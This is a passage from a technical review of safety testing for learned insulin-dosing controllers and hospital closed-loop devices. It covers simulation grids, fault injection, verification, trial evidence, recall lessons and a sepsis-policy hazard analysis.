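The phases from the earlier hazard analysis were overnight, meal, after a correction, exercise, and sensor or infusion-set change. A plan could apply four disturbances in each phase, at five levels:

| Disturbance | Levels |
|---|---|
| Sensor error | −40%, −20%, 0, +20%, +40% |
| Gap in sensor readings | 0, 10, 20, 60, 120 minutes |
| Share of each dose that reaches the body | 100%, 90%, 75%, 50%, 0 |
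| Change in insulin sensitivity | −50%, −30%, 0, +30%, +100% |

Testing every combination on the usual 30 virtual patients takes:

5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 combinations

625 × 5 phases × 30 patients = 93,750 runs

Simulating a day takes under two seconds, according to the 2012 review *Diabetes Technology*. If every run covers one simulated day, one processor needs at most 52 hours for all the runs, plus the controller's computing time.

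Levels should come from evidence about real devices and people where it exists. Blauw and colleagues worried most about sensor errors of 40% or more, so the plan includes them. Toffanin (2020) varied insulin sensitivity by 30% in both directions when testing an open-source controller. The plan adds −50% for an infection that doubles insulin needs and +100% for exercise that doubles the effect of each unit. Levels should also fall on both sides of each operating limit. If the device has to enter its fallback mode after 15 minutes without data, a 10-minute gap tests the policy and a 20-minute gap tests the switch to fallback. At least one level should be severe enough to cause failures, so the team learns where the controller fails.

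A coarse grid shows roughly where safe behaviour ends, and the team can then sample more densely there. In the earlier correction example, a sensor that read 40% high took the user's glucose from 150 to 50 mg/dL. At 20% high, the same calculation gives 80. Three more runs narrow down the threshold:

| Sensor error | Final glucose |
|---|---|
| +30% | 65 |
| +35% | 57.5 |
| +37.5% | 53.75 |

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, a team needs about 300 runs without a failure. Repeating the entire test plan 300 times would take one processor almost two years, so the team should run most of its repeats on the patients and combinations closest to a hazard.

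When simulations sample dangerous conditions densely, the raw failure rate is not a meaningful estimate of risk in daily life. If half the runs in a dangerous region fail but its conditions occur on one night in 1,000, that region contributes one failure in 2,000 nights. This calculation requires knowing how often each combination of conditions occurs, which nobody has measured for many combinations.

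After retraining the policy on the failures, the team should test it on levels and patients held back from training. A policy trained on 20-minute gaps may handle those but fail on 25-minute ones.

### Strong averages and vulnerable patients

Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, used proximal policy optimisation, a common training method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. Their controller receives an hour of glucose readings and no meal announcements. It has two safety mechanisms. One is a reward that halves outside 70–180 mg/dL and drops to zero below 50. The other is a separate module that multiplies the policy's dose by:

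(glucose ÷ 112.5) × (glucose ÷ previous glucose)²

The module stops insulin below 80 mg/dL and reduces it at night.

The simulation ran for ten days on each of the 30 virtual patients, with varied meal sizes and times. Median time in range was 87.5%. The lowest time in range was 76.7%, in a child, and the most time spent below 70 mg/dL was 2.0%, in an adolescent. No patient's glucose went below 50 or above 300 mg/dL.

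These are good results for the worst patients, but Zhao and colleagues trained a separate policy for each patient and tested it on that same patient. Each policy took more than 4,000 simulated days of training, or about 11 years. Policies can do much worse on unfamiliar patients, as the benchmark by Kwon and colleagues showed. The safety module also doesn't account for insulin on board. At a steady 180 mg/dL it multiplies every dose by 1.6, even if three units are still acting, and the policy doesn't receive past doses either. A policy trained on one patient may learn doses small enough to compensate, but the design doesn't ensure that those doses will be small enough for other patients.

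In *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) focused on patients whose poor results can be hidden by averages. Their main controller forecasts glucose with a neural network, simulates each dosing plan several times with random errors, and judges the plan largely by its worst outcomes. It is not a reinforcement-learning policy. They tested it on ten virtual patients and reported results separately for the worst fifth, or two patients.

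| Condition | Average time in range | Average time below 70 mg/dL | Time below 70 mg/dL, worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 77.6% | 3.8% | 11.0% |
| Sensor noise | 77.6% | 6.8% | 30.5% |
| 5% of readings missing | 72.3% | 9.2% | 37.4% |
| Doses delayed by five minutes | 72.7% | 8.6% | 34.0% |
| Random dose errors | 72.6% | 10.3% | 24.0% |

Under normal conditions, average time below 70 mg/dL met the usual goal of less than 4%, but the worst fifth spent more than two and a half hours a day below that level. Sensor noise left average time in range unchanged but nearly tripled the worst fifth's time below 70 mg/dL. With 5% of readings missing, the worst fifth's time below 70 mg/dL reached about nine hours a day. In a separate analysis of four difficult cases, one virtual patient spent 38.9% of the time below range.

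Zhang and colleagues also tried a version in which a reinforcement-learning policy suggested doses for the planner to consider. Average time below range rose slightly, from 3.8% to 4.0%, but for the worst fifth of patients it fell from 11.0% to 6.7%. A team that compared only the averages would have rejected this version, even though it was better for the most vulnerable patients.

Some of the study's comparisons need caution. One gives the main controller's worst-fifth figure as 7.3% instead of 11.0%. A safe reinforcement-learning controller scores 10.1%, so which of the two looks safer depends on which figure is right. The software that enforces dose limits also changed every dose in the run the researchers analysed, by an average of 1.7 units, so the results reflect the limits at least as much as the planner. When the researchers fitted the limits to each patient, the share of changed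 doses fell to 72%.

Their version of proximal policy optimisation achieved 23.9% time in range, against a median of 87.5% for Zhao and colleagues' version in the same simulator. Zhao and colleagues couldn't get the standard method to learn until they modified it. A reviewer should therefore give little weight to a controller outperforming a reinforcement-learning baseline unless its developers tuned the baseline about as carefully as the controller.

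### Injecting faults from recall reports

*Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ren and Kouzel, 2022) bases its simulated faults on FDA recalls of glucose monitors and insulin pumps. One recalled device slowed down after about two months of use and stopped subtracting insulin on board correctly. The testbed simulates such faults by setting a value to zero, freezing it, or adding or subtracting an error.

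The researchers combined 14 fault scenarios with nine combinations of start time and duration and seven starting glucose levels, giving 882 simulations. Faults led to hazards in 33.9% of runs in one patient simulator and 39.3% in the other. These percentages don't estimate how often faults occur. The testbed ran two conventional controllers and no learned policy, but a team could connect its own policy and run the same faults. The results don't show which virtual patients did worst.

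The study also compared simulated glucose with real records. The researchers fitted virtual patients to people from a clinical trial and gave each virtual patient the insulin doses the real person had received. In one example, the simulated trace followed the real one for six hours and then drifted away. The researchers attribute this to food and activity that the simulator couldn't predict.

### Searching for failures automatically

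A grid becomes impractical when disturbances change over time. If sensor error can take one of five values in each hour of a day, there are 5²⁴, or about 60 million billion, possible days. Automated failure search uses an optimisation program to look for the most dangerous days. The program runs a simulation, records the lowest glucose, changes the disturbances slightly and keeps the changes that push glucose lower.

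Suppose it starts with the 20% sensor error above, which takes the user from 150 to 80 mg/dL. The program then adds a pen injection of 0.6 units that the controller doesn't know about. By itself, with an accurate sensor, this would also have taken glucose to 80. Together, the two disturbances take it to 50:

150 − 70 − 30 = 50 mg/dL

The search needs only the simulator's output, so it works with a policy of any size and can vary dozens of quantities at once. At two seconds each, 20,000 runs take about 11 hours. But the search can get stuck on a mild failure and miss a worse one elsewhere. Even if it finds no failures, a different search or simulator might.

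### Proving a limit on the dose

Formal verification can prove that a network never breaks a stated rule for any input in a given range. Consider a tiny controller with two units, each of which outputs zero or a positive number:

dose = 0.02 × max(0, glucose − 110) + 0.05 × max(0, glucose − previous glucose)

The team wants to prove that the dose never exceeds 0.2 units when both readings are between 70 and 90 mg/dL. In that range the first term is always zero. The second is largest when glucose jumps from 70 to 90, which gives 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit. The proof fails, and the verifier returns the readings that break the rule. A user who has just eaten glucose tablets might produce such readings. If the designer reduces the coefficient from 0.05 to 0.01, the largest possible dose is 0.2 units, and the rule holds for every pair of readings in the range, including untested pairs.

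Real networks are much harder to verify. Each unit of this kind is either on or off, so two units have four combinations and 300 units have about 10⁹⁰. Verification programs rule out most combinations without checking each one. Reluplex, an early program from 2017, handled aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units. Newer programs can handle far larger networks when the range of inputs is small. *RL-STPA* still lists size as a severe obstacle and notes that verification usually requires a simplified policy.

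The proof above also concerns a single dose. To prove that glucose stays above 54 mg/dL all day, a verifier has to follow 288 doses through the equations that model the body. The calculated range of possible glucose values tends to widen at each step, until it includes dangerous values even for a safe controller. Proofs are therefore most practical for short rules about doses, and a shield can often enforce those directly.

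### Why old records can't test new doses

Hospitals and manufacturers have large collections of glucose and insulin records, but these can't be used to reliably estimate how a new policy would have performed at doses patients never received. For example, if nobody at 250 mg/dL ever got more than three units, the records contain no outcome for a policy that would give five. A statistical model will still produce an estimate by extrapolating from lower doses, but the estimate can't be checked against the records.

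One common method avoids this guesswork by giving more weight to the records in which the old treatment happened to match the new policy. This quickly runs out of data. Suppose the old controller chose the new policy's preferred dose 10% of the time, independently at each five-minute step. The chance that a recorded hour matches at all 12 steps is:

0.1¹² = one in a trillion

Having larger doses in the records doesn't solve the problem, because people usually took them for a reason. If most five-unit doses came before unrecorded meals, five units will appear to rarely cause low blood sugar, and a policy that gave five units without a meal would look safe.

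Another problem is that records may come from the wrong setting. Zhang and colleagues added intensive-care records to the simulated data that trained their forecasting network. A program trained to tell the two sources apart scored 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers used the records to improve forecasts, explicitly not as clinical validation. Old records are useful for finding realistic sensor errors and glucose patterns to simulate, but they can't replace a test of the doses themselves.

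### What simulators leave out

*A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* points out that the UVA/Padova simulator doesn't model physical activity. The test plan above imitates exercise by raising insulin sensitivity, so it doesn't cover sprints that raise glucose. The paper used a different simulator, from Oregon Health & Science University. Its developers built the virtual patients from 20 people's data on meals and aerobic exercise.

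Illness is harder to simulate because it can change insulin needs, appetite and food absorption together over several days. Lowering insulin sensitivity by 50% reproduces only the change in insulin needs. The tester also has to add infusion-set failures to the simulation. A fixed 50% loss of insulin delivery is a useful start, but a real set may leak slowly and then block completely.

Real eating is less regular than a list of meals with small random changes. People snack, leave food unfinished and eat to treat low blood glucose. *Mathematical Models of Meal Amount and Timing Variability* (Camerlingo, Vettoretti and Sparacino, 2020) models variation in how much people eat and when. It adds this variation to the simulator from *Type 1 diabetes patient decision simulator for in silico testing* (Vettoretti, Facchinetti and colleagues, 2018), which combines patients' treatment decisions with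 the UVA/Padova equations. A team could extend this approach to people who sleep through an alarm, distrust the device or inject insulin with a pen, but it would need evidence from real people to set how often each of these happens.

### Signs that a controller fits only its simulator

A reviewer might notice that, on the day Zhao and colleagues examined in detail, their controller's insulin peaked about half an hour before breakfast, although nobody had announced a meal. They suggest that the policy had learned the simulator's schedule, with breakfast at around six. The policy's inputs don't include the time, so it would have had to infer it from the glucose trace. The night-time rule in the safety module may also have contributed. Either way, a user who slept late would get the insulin without the food. If the early dose were 1.5 units and each unit lowered glucose by 50 mg/dL, someone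 at 120 mg/dL would fall to 45 mg/dL.

The reviewer can ask for the same simulated day to be run again with breakfast three hours late, and then with no breakfast. A controller that responds to the patient should delay or withhold the extra insulin, while one that has memorised the schedule will give it at the usual time.

The team can also expose the same weakness by running the policy on virtual patients it never trained on, replacing the sensor model with errors recorded from real sensors, or doubling the usual variation in meal times. The most demanding test is to move the policy to a simulator with different equations, without retraining it. A large drop in performance shows that the doses depend on details that differ between the two simulators, and the team should identify those details before the policy doses a person. The drop doesn't prove that the first simulator was wrong, since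 the second may be less realistic.

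## Checking the analysis against trials and incident reports

A controller that performs well in two simulators with different equations may still fail in a person. There is very little human evidence on controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Several trials that sound like tests of such controllers tested something else, so a safety team has to check what each one tested before counting it in a policy's favour.

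| Controller | Where its doses come from | Evidence in people |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning policy | Trial and error against a reward | A hospital trial in 16 patients, and a trial of an add-on that has yet to report |
| Imitating neural network | Copying an existing controller | 20-hour sessions in 15 adults, and a week at home in six |
| Conventional fully closed loop | Models and rules that engineers wrote | Small feasibility studies, with larger trials under way |

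### Reinforcement learning in people

The closest match to the device in the running example is from the University of Virginia (UVA). Researchers there had built AIDANET, a system that can run as a fully closed loop, and then used reinforcement learning to train an extra component that gives early insulin doses. UVA School of Medicine announced in *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (February 2025) that evidence from a computer simulation had helped the researchers get FDA approval for a trial.

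*Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, a registry entry copied on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes the plan for a trial of 16 adults. Participants first use ordinary AIDANET at home for a week, then stay in a hotel for three days, and later use the version with the learned component at home for a week. In the hotel they use each version for 18 hours, according to BiotechHunter's copy of the entry. The trial was due to finish in July 2025, but both copies still list it as open to participants, and no results appear to have been published.

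A second, larger trial, *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming*, lists 50 adults between April 2026 and April 2027, with four weeks on "AIDANET AI", two on ordinary AIDANET and two on a hybrid loop. Its similar title suggests that it tests the same learned component. Most of the 12 study visits are by telephone, according to UVA Health, so staff will watch these participants less closely than the ones in the hotel.

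In both trials, the learned component adds doses to those of a controller that already works. This shortens the hazard analysis, since the main new danger is an early meal dose when no meal is coming. It also means that if nobody comes to harm, the result would support using this add-on inside AIDANET, but would be much weaker evidence for a policy that sets every dose.

Reinforcement learning has also set insulin doses in hospital. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes a system that learned insulin regimens by interacting with a model of the patient. In a trial of 16 people with type 2 diabetes, average daily finger-prick glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL, with no severe hypoglycaemia and no high glucose with ketones. But the trial had no comparison group, and glucose often falls in hospital anyway because staff control meals and monitor treatment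 more closely, so the drop can't be credited to the policy alone. These patients also had type 2 diabetes and took insulin on a regimen, whereas a pump policy has to choose a dose every five minutes.

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomised trials and describes none of them as testing reinforcement learning. In one, a machine-learning system recommended doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes over five days. Time in range was 76.4% for these patients and 73.6% for those whose doses were chosen by senior endocrinologists. The trial did not test the software by itself, because doctors decided whether to accept its recommendations. They accepted 98.9%, but the other 1.1% may have included the system's most dangerous doses, which a closed-loop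 device would have delivered.

Hospitals have also tried conventional automated insulin delivery. ADA Meeting News (2026) reports that in the AIDING trial, patients on automated delivery had glucose in range 67.7% of the time, compared with 40.8% for those on injections. Readers could easily assume that three headlines containing "AI", "automated" and "hospital" describe results about the same technology.

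### Networks that copy a tested controller

UVA's "Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas" trial tested a network that had learned to reproduce the doses of UVA's own model predictive controller from about 4.5 million simulated days of that controller's behaviour. It did not test reinforcement learning, though it is the trial people most often mistake for such a test. UVA School of Medicine's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* reports that 15 adults took part. Each spent one 20-hour hotel session on the network and another on the original controller, in random order.

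| | Neural network | Original controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 86.1% | 87.3% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Average glucose | 130 mg/dL | 132 mg/dL |
| Computing time per dose | 1.4 ms | 8.3 ms |

These figures are rounded from Rodrigues and colleagues. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report 87.5% time in range for the original controller, but this small discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion. After statistical adjustment, the two controllers differed by 0.63 percentage points. Nobody had an adverse event. The trial was designed to show that a pump's weak processor could run the same treatment, and it was too small to establish formally that the network is no worse than the original controller.

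For a safety team, the comparison of doses is more useful than the comparison of glucose. The researchers ran both controllers on identical inputs and found an average difference of 0.031 units an hour. Over a 20-hour session this adds up to:

0.031 × 20 = 0.62 units

If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, delivering the whole 0.62-unit difference at once would lower it by only 31 mg/dL. But 0.62 units is an average over 15 people, and it could also arise if 14 of them had no difference and the last had a difference of 9.3 units. That is very unlikely, and the team can rule it out by asking for the largest single difference too.

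A later version shrank the network to 11 kilobytes, about a three-hundredth of its previous size. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) describes a trial in which six adults used it for a week in daily life. Rodrigues and colleagues report that they spent 67.7% of the time in range without announcing meals. In a check against past data, 99% of the network's small doses were within 0.032 units of the original's, and none differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. A device that doses 288 times a day would give about three doses a day outside that margin, and the team would want to see those.

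UVA has since tested AIDANET in more people. According to the conference report *ATTD 2026 Day #2 Highlights* (Close Concerns, 2026), 34 adults, young adults and adolescents used it at home for a week without meal doses, after five days of supervised training in a hotel. Their average glucose was no worse, within a margin of 10 mg/dL, than in a week on their usual hybrid loop. AIDANET contains a neural network, a module that recognises meals and another that adapts to the user, so it falls between the second and third rows of the first table.

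If a controller trained to imitate an existing one gives nearly the same doses, years of evidence about the existing controller largely apply to it, and an engineer can check any new dose against what the existing controller would have given. A policy trained by reinforcement learning is supposed to find doses that no earlier controller would have given. There is no reference to check those doses against, so the manufacturer has to collect the human evidence from scratch.

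### Fully closed loops without reinforcement learning

The best-documented recent example is MiniMed Vivera. When the software detects an unannounced meal, it estimates how much of the carbohydrate is not yet covered by insulin. According to Close Concerns, it then uses a four-hour glucose forecast to pick the largest dose that should still leave the user at their target. That forecast is twice as long as the one used by Kwon and colleagues' shield in simulation.

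Tirosh, Wheeler and colleagues published the first results in October 2026. The 24 adults in their study, all with type 1 diabetes, used Vivera for three consecutive phases of three weeks. Isaacs summarises the results:

| Phase | Time in range |
|---|---|
| Announce every meal | 82.3% |
| Announce no meals | 73.8% |
| Announce meals at will | 76.7% |

Time below 54 mg/dL was between 0.2% and 0.3% in every phase, and no serious adverse event was related to the device. Without announcements, participants spent about two hours less per day in range, with no noticeable increase in dangerous lows. This is encouraging, but participants already had well-controlled diabetes, with about 83% time in range on their previous system.

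Young people did less well in a separate study that Close Concerns covers. The 13 participants, aged 8 to 17, had 74% time in range when they announced meals and 65% when they didn't, though their long-term glucose was higher to begin with. A manufacturer would need evidence from adolescents to include them in its operating limits.

Vivera also adapts its settings over time. In early data from 14 of the adults, time in range improved over the three weeks without announcements. The improvement is a good sign for users, but the adaptation complicates the safety evidence because the settings in the third week differed from those in the first.

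The conventional systems increasingly contain learned parts. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that detects meals and recommends a dose for each. It detected 83.3% of meals, on average 25.9 minutes after they began, and 16.6% of its detections were false. At three detections a day, that is about one false detection every two days. The earlier hazard list included a meal-sized dose after glucose tablets, and this trial shows that mistaken meal detection happens in people as well as in simulators. The danger of each false detection depends on how much insulin the system delivers in response.

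Another trial in the review by Rodrigues and colleagues included a learned safeguard, a neural network that predicts low blood glucose and stops insulin delivery. Participants used it for 76 hours in total, including during exercise in a clinic, and had no adverse events. Both systems in the trial had this safeguard, so comparing them can't show how many episodes of low blood glucose it prevented.

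### The bars in the 2026 roadmap

The roadmap that supplied the definition of a fully closed loop also sets out what one should achieve. Marks, Hilliard and colleagues published it in October 2026. It comes from Breakthrough T1D, a diabetes research charity, and it applies the same standards to every technology, including learned controllers. Isaacs describes four classes, based on time in tight range (70–140 mg/dL):

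| Class | Time in tight range | Time below 54 mg/dL | Exercise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Over 50% | Under 1% | None |
| 2 | Over 70% | Under 1% | None |
| 1 | Over 90% | Under 1% | None |
| 1a | Over 90% | Under 1% | No time below 54 mg/dL during 30 minutes of moderate exercise |

Every class also requires results from validated questionnaires. People who start with high distress or a poor quality of life must improve, and those already doing well must not get worse. The trials must enrol a representative population, so that a device isn't tested only on very engaged users who eat little carbohydrate.

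Class 3, the lowest standard, is achievable. It corresponds to roughly 70% of the time in the ordinary range, and Vivera exceeded that without announcements, although its effect on users' distress remains untested. Class 1 is close to normal biology, since people without diabetes spent 93% of the time in tight range in data on 8,687 people that Close Concerns reports.

The criteria are weaker as safety requirements. If the 1% limit applies to the average across participants, a controller can reach Class 1 while repeatedly overdosing a few people. In the exercise test, participants start with glucose in tight range and have eaten nothing for two hours, which limits their insulin on board. A run an hour after lunch is more dangerous because much of the meal dose is still acting, yet a device could earn any of the four classes without being tested under those conditions. The hazard analysis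 already lists overlapping phases such as this one, so the team should add its own test of exercise soon after a meal.

### What a trial without severe events can exclude

Suppose nobody in the Vivera study had a severe event of any kind. The 24 adults took part for nine weeks each, which gives:

24 × 9 ÷ 52.2 = 4.1 person-years

If severe events happen independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rate × person-years). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05:

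upper bound = 3 ÷ person-years = 3 ÷ 4.1 ≈ 0.7 per person-year

The trial would be compatible with each user having a severe event about every 16 months, which is too often for a commercial device. To lower the upper bound on the rate to 0.1 events per person-year, or one event per user in ten years, a manufacturer would need about 30 person-years without an event.

Even 4.1 person-years overstates the relevant time, because participants announced their meals for at least a third of it. The next table applies the formula to several trials, counting only time on the named system. It assumes no severe events in any trial, including the two that have not yet reported results.

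| System | People and time | Person-years | Upper bound per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network copy | 15 for 20 hours | 0.03 | 88 |
| Reinforcement-learning add-on, first trial | 16 for about 8 days | 0.34 | 9 |
| Vivera with no announcements | 24 for 3 weeks | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| AIDANET AI, second trial | 50 for 4 weeks | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Vivera, all phases | 24 for 9 weeks | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| twiist in type 2 diabetes | 307 for 13 weeks | 76 | 0.04 |

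The last row is a much larger trial of a conventional system, also covered in Isaacs, with no recorded severe hypoglycaemia. Pooling the two trials of the learned add-on would give a bound of about 0.7.

*Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* provides a possible benchmark for new devices. It reports 1.82 cases of severe hypoglycaemia per 100 patient-years, or 0.018 per person-year, with two older Medtronic systems. Lowering the upper bound on a new device's rate to this figure would take about 165 event-free person-years, more than twice as many as the twiist trial supplied. The benchmark is itself uncertain because its trial assigned 129 people to automated delivery for six months, which implies about one event. The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere between 0.05 and 10 per 100 patient-years.

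Person-years also conceal how few people took part. If a policy is dangerous for one user in 20, perhaps because they are unusually sensitive to insulin, the chance that a trial of 24 includes none of them is:

0.95²⁴ = 29%

Following the same 24 people for ten years would shrink the bound on their average rate but leave this 29% unchanged. Only recruiting more people, and more varied ones, would reduce it.

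Pivotal trials, the large trials that support an application to a regulator, will help. Close Concerns' *Insulet initiates EVOLVE pivotal trial for fully closed-loop AID in T2D* reports plans to enroll up to 350 adults with type 2 diabetes. MedTech Dive reports that Medtronic has started a pivotal trial of Vivera and that Tandem planned to start one for its own system in 2026. These trials will provide a good deal of evidence about fully closed loops, but they can't supply the missing years for a reinforcement-learning policy that gives different doses.

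### Using small trials anyway

A trial with no severe events still produces many milder ones. In the Vivera phase without announcements, 24 people took part for three weeks, about 12,100 hours in total, and spent 0.2–0.3% of that time, or roughly 24 to 36 hours, below 54 mg/dL. In a trial of a learned policy, the team could trace each such low to the dose that led to it, identify the policy's inputs and check which entry on the list of unsafe control actions it matches. This is a better use of a small trial than estimating a severe-event rate from zero events, because a low that matches no entry reveals a gap in the analysis.

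The team should also count the glucose lows that users stopped by eating and the doses that the shield reduced, since both are far more common than severe events. If the shield cut 40 meal doses in a week and 30 of them followed glucose tablets, the policy is probably mistaking the tablets for meals, and the team has learned this without anyone being hurt.

Each trial's entry criteria need the same attention. The first trial of UVA's learned component excludes anyone who is pregnant, takes steroids, or has had ketoacidosis or a seizure from low glucose in the past year. These precautions are sensible, but the results will not support operating limits that include such people. Participants also need a companion who knows the emergency procedures and either lives with them or is within about 30 minutes. In STPA terms, the companion is a controller who can give glucagon or call for help. If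 the manufacturer sold the device to people living alone with no such companion nearby, it would be removing a safeguard that was present throughout the trial.

### Recalls traced back to the analysis

Recalls draw on far more device use than any trial. None of the three recalls below involved a reinforcement-learning policy, but such a policy would depend on the same kinds of phone, sensor and alarm.

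In May 2024, the FDA announced a recall of version 2.7 of Tandem's t:connect app for iPhones, in its most serious class. The app could crash repeatedly, with the phone restarting it each time. The extra Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery sooner than the user expected, and a pump without power delivers no insulin. The FDA reported 224 injuries and no deaths as of mid-April.

The app didn't command a wrong dose, so a team that looked only at dosing commands would have missed the problem. The team could have caught it in the second step, when it draws the control structure. The line between the phone and the pump represents messages, and each message uses some of the pump's battery. If the drawing had shown that the phone could drain the battery, the team would have asked in the fourth step what happens when the phone sends too many messages. The same question would apply to a learned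 policy that ran on a phone and sent the pump a new rate every five minutes.

In November 2025, Abbott warned that some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings over long periods. A user might respond by eating sugar or skipping insulin. Abbott had received 736 reports of serious adverse events worldwide and seven reports of deaths possibly linked to the problem.

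The entry "the policy withholds insulin while true glucose is above target" belongs to the third step of the analysis. Most of the earlier examples involved sensors that read too high, which teams worry about because they lead to overdoses, but this hazard arises when a sensor reads too low. A sensor that reads 40% low shows 110 mg/dL when true glucose is 183, so a controller with a target of 110 would hold the user at 183 indefinitely. A sensor stuck at 60 is worse, because the operating limit that stops insulin below 70 would then withhold insulin however high true glucose rose. The two-hour limit on stopping insulin, suggested earlier as part of the fallback mode, protects the user in this case. The simulator tests should include a false low that lasts all night, because an intermittent error wouldn't expose the problem.

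In 2025, Dexcom recalled some of the handheld receivers that display its sensors' readings because a faulty speaker could leave the user without an audible alarm. This failure relates to the first step of the analysis, where the team records what would prompt someone to prevent each hazard. A sleeping parent needs a sound, so the team should have listed the speaker as part of that safeguard and asked how anyone would discover a broken speaker before they needed the alarm.

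Assigning a fault to a step is easy once the recall notice has explained it. The manufacturers may have listed these hazards but judged them unlikely or controlled them badly. The exercise is still worth repeating with every relevant recall, provided the team checks whether its own list already contains the fault before reading the explanation.

### Why report counts are not rates

The FDA publishes the reports it receives about medical devices, but warns against using them to calculate how often a problem occurs or to compare devices. In the Abbott case, for example, about three million of the affected sensors and 57 of the 736 serious events worldwide were in the United States, which gives 1.9 events per 100,000 sensors. Mistakenly dividing the worldwide total by the number of US sensors gives 25 per 100,000.

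That second figure isn't a rate either. The denominator is too large, because many of the three million sensors were still in their boxes and only some of those in use were faulty. The numerator may be too low, because some users never report an injury or never realise that the sensor caused it. It may also be too high, because some reports describe events that would have happened anyway, or the same event twice. Counts also tend to jump after a recall makes the news, even if the device is no more dangerous than before.

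A fully closed loop may make under-reporting worse. A user who chooses a dose and then has a severe low knows which dose to blame, but when a policy gives hundreds of doses a day, the user may attribute the low to something else, such as a long walk. Pump records would help if the manufacturer retrieved them after every report and reran the policy on the stored inputs.

One credible report is enough to add a scenario to the analysis, however rare it turns out to be. Estimating a rate requires a known group of users, a record of how long each used the device, and follow-up with all of them about severe events, including those who never complained. In six days, 10,000 users would accumulate the 165 person-years that no small trial could supply.

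## Applying the analysis where a clinician supervises

People usually use insulin pumps at home, where they may be alone or asleep. In hospitals, closed-loop devices can control sedation, blood pressure and breathing, with a nurse or doctor nearby. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers both these devices and insulin pumps. It makes no specific recommendations for machine learning and advises manufacturers to discuss learned controllers with the agency.

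### How hospital loops differ from insulin

Propofol is a sedative that clinicians give into a vein. Norepinephrine is a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

| | Insulin at home | Propofol | Norepinephrine | Oxygen from a ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Peaks after one to two hours | Peaks after about three minutes | Acts within minutes | Acts within minutes |
| Remedy for too much | Sugar or glucagon | Stop the drug, support breathing | Lower the rate gradually | Lower the oxygen setting |
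| Danger if delivery stops | Ketoacidosis within hours | Waking during the procedure | Very low blood pressure within minutes | Lack of oxygen within minutes |
| Signal | Glucose under the skin, about 15 minutes late | Brain activity, breathing or responsiveness | Blood pressure | Oxygen saturation, measured through the skin |
| Who can take over | User or caregiver | Clinician in the room | Nurse or doctor on the unit | Nurse or doctor on the unit |

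An overdose of a short-acting drug wears off soon after the pump stops, but an interruption is more dangerous for the same reason. If half of the norepinephrine in the body disappears every two minutes, only about 3% is left after ten minutes. Stopping the pump is a sensible first response to low glucose or to a sedated patient who has stopped breathing, but it could be fatal for a patient who depends on a vasopressor.

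A nearby clinician may have only minutes to act, so they are not necessarily a better safeguard than a sleeping parent. *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response* raises the concern that closed-loop devices may give caregivers a false sense of security. An unconscious patient can't report symptoms or refuse a dose, so the control structure has to show the patient issuing no commands.

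*The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* distinguishes between a ventilator that only delivers the oxygen level a clinician has set and one that changes the level to keep the patient's saturation on target. The second takes over a clinical decision. It could also hide worsening lungs, because saturation would look normal while the ventilator supplied more and more oxygen. Staff would therefore need an alarm on the oxygen setting as well as on saturation.

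A device's hazards depend on its setting, even when the drug is the same. In *Feasibility of fully automated closed-loop glucose control using continuous subcutaneous glucose measurements*, researchers ran closed-loop insulin delivery in intensive care for up to 48 hours. Staff managed nutrition and treated low glucose under local protocols, so unannounced snacks and unanswered bedroom alarms would barely appear in the hazard list.

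### A sepsis policy that recommends doses

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, and researchers have used hospital records to train policies that recommend doses of both. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, University of York, 2021) adapts one of these policies and analyses its hazards.

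The analysis begins with a model of the clinical workflow. A doctor chooses the doses, sees the policy's recommendation and then makes the final decision. A nurse gives the drugs. Because the doctor chooses before seeing the recommendation, researchers can later measure how often it changes the doctor's decision, including through automation bias.

Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers then analysed vasopressor delivery. They used SHARD, a method that checks each step against five guidewords: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. These largely match STPA's types of unsafe control action. The team found six hazards but left out early treatment, because research into its benefits was still under way.

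The hazard studied in detail was a sudden change between two consecutive doses. A sharp drop in the dose can cause very low blood pressure, while a sharp rise can cause high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm. An analyst who considered each dose separately could miss this hazard, since each dose might be acceptable by itself.

The team listed 19 possible causes. Six arise when the nurse gives the drug, three in the doctor's decision, five in the design and training of the policy, and five in its input data, such as test results from the wrong patient. The team used the policy's causes to derive a main requirement, that sudden changes in recommended doses should be close to clinicians' practice, and five supporting requirements.

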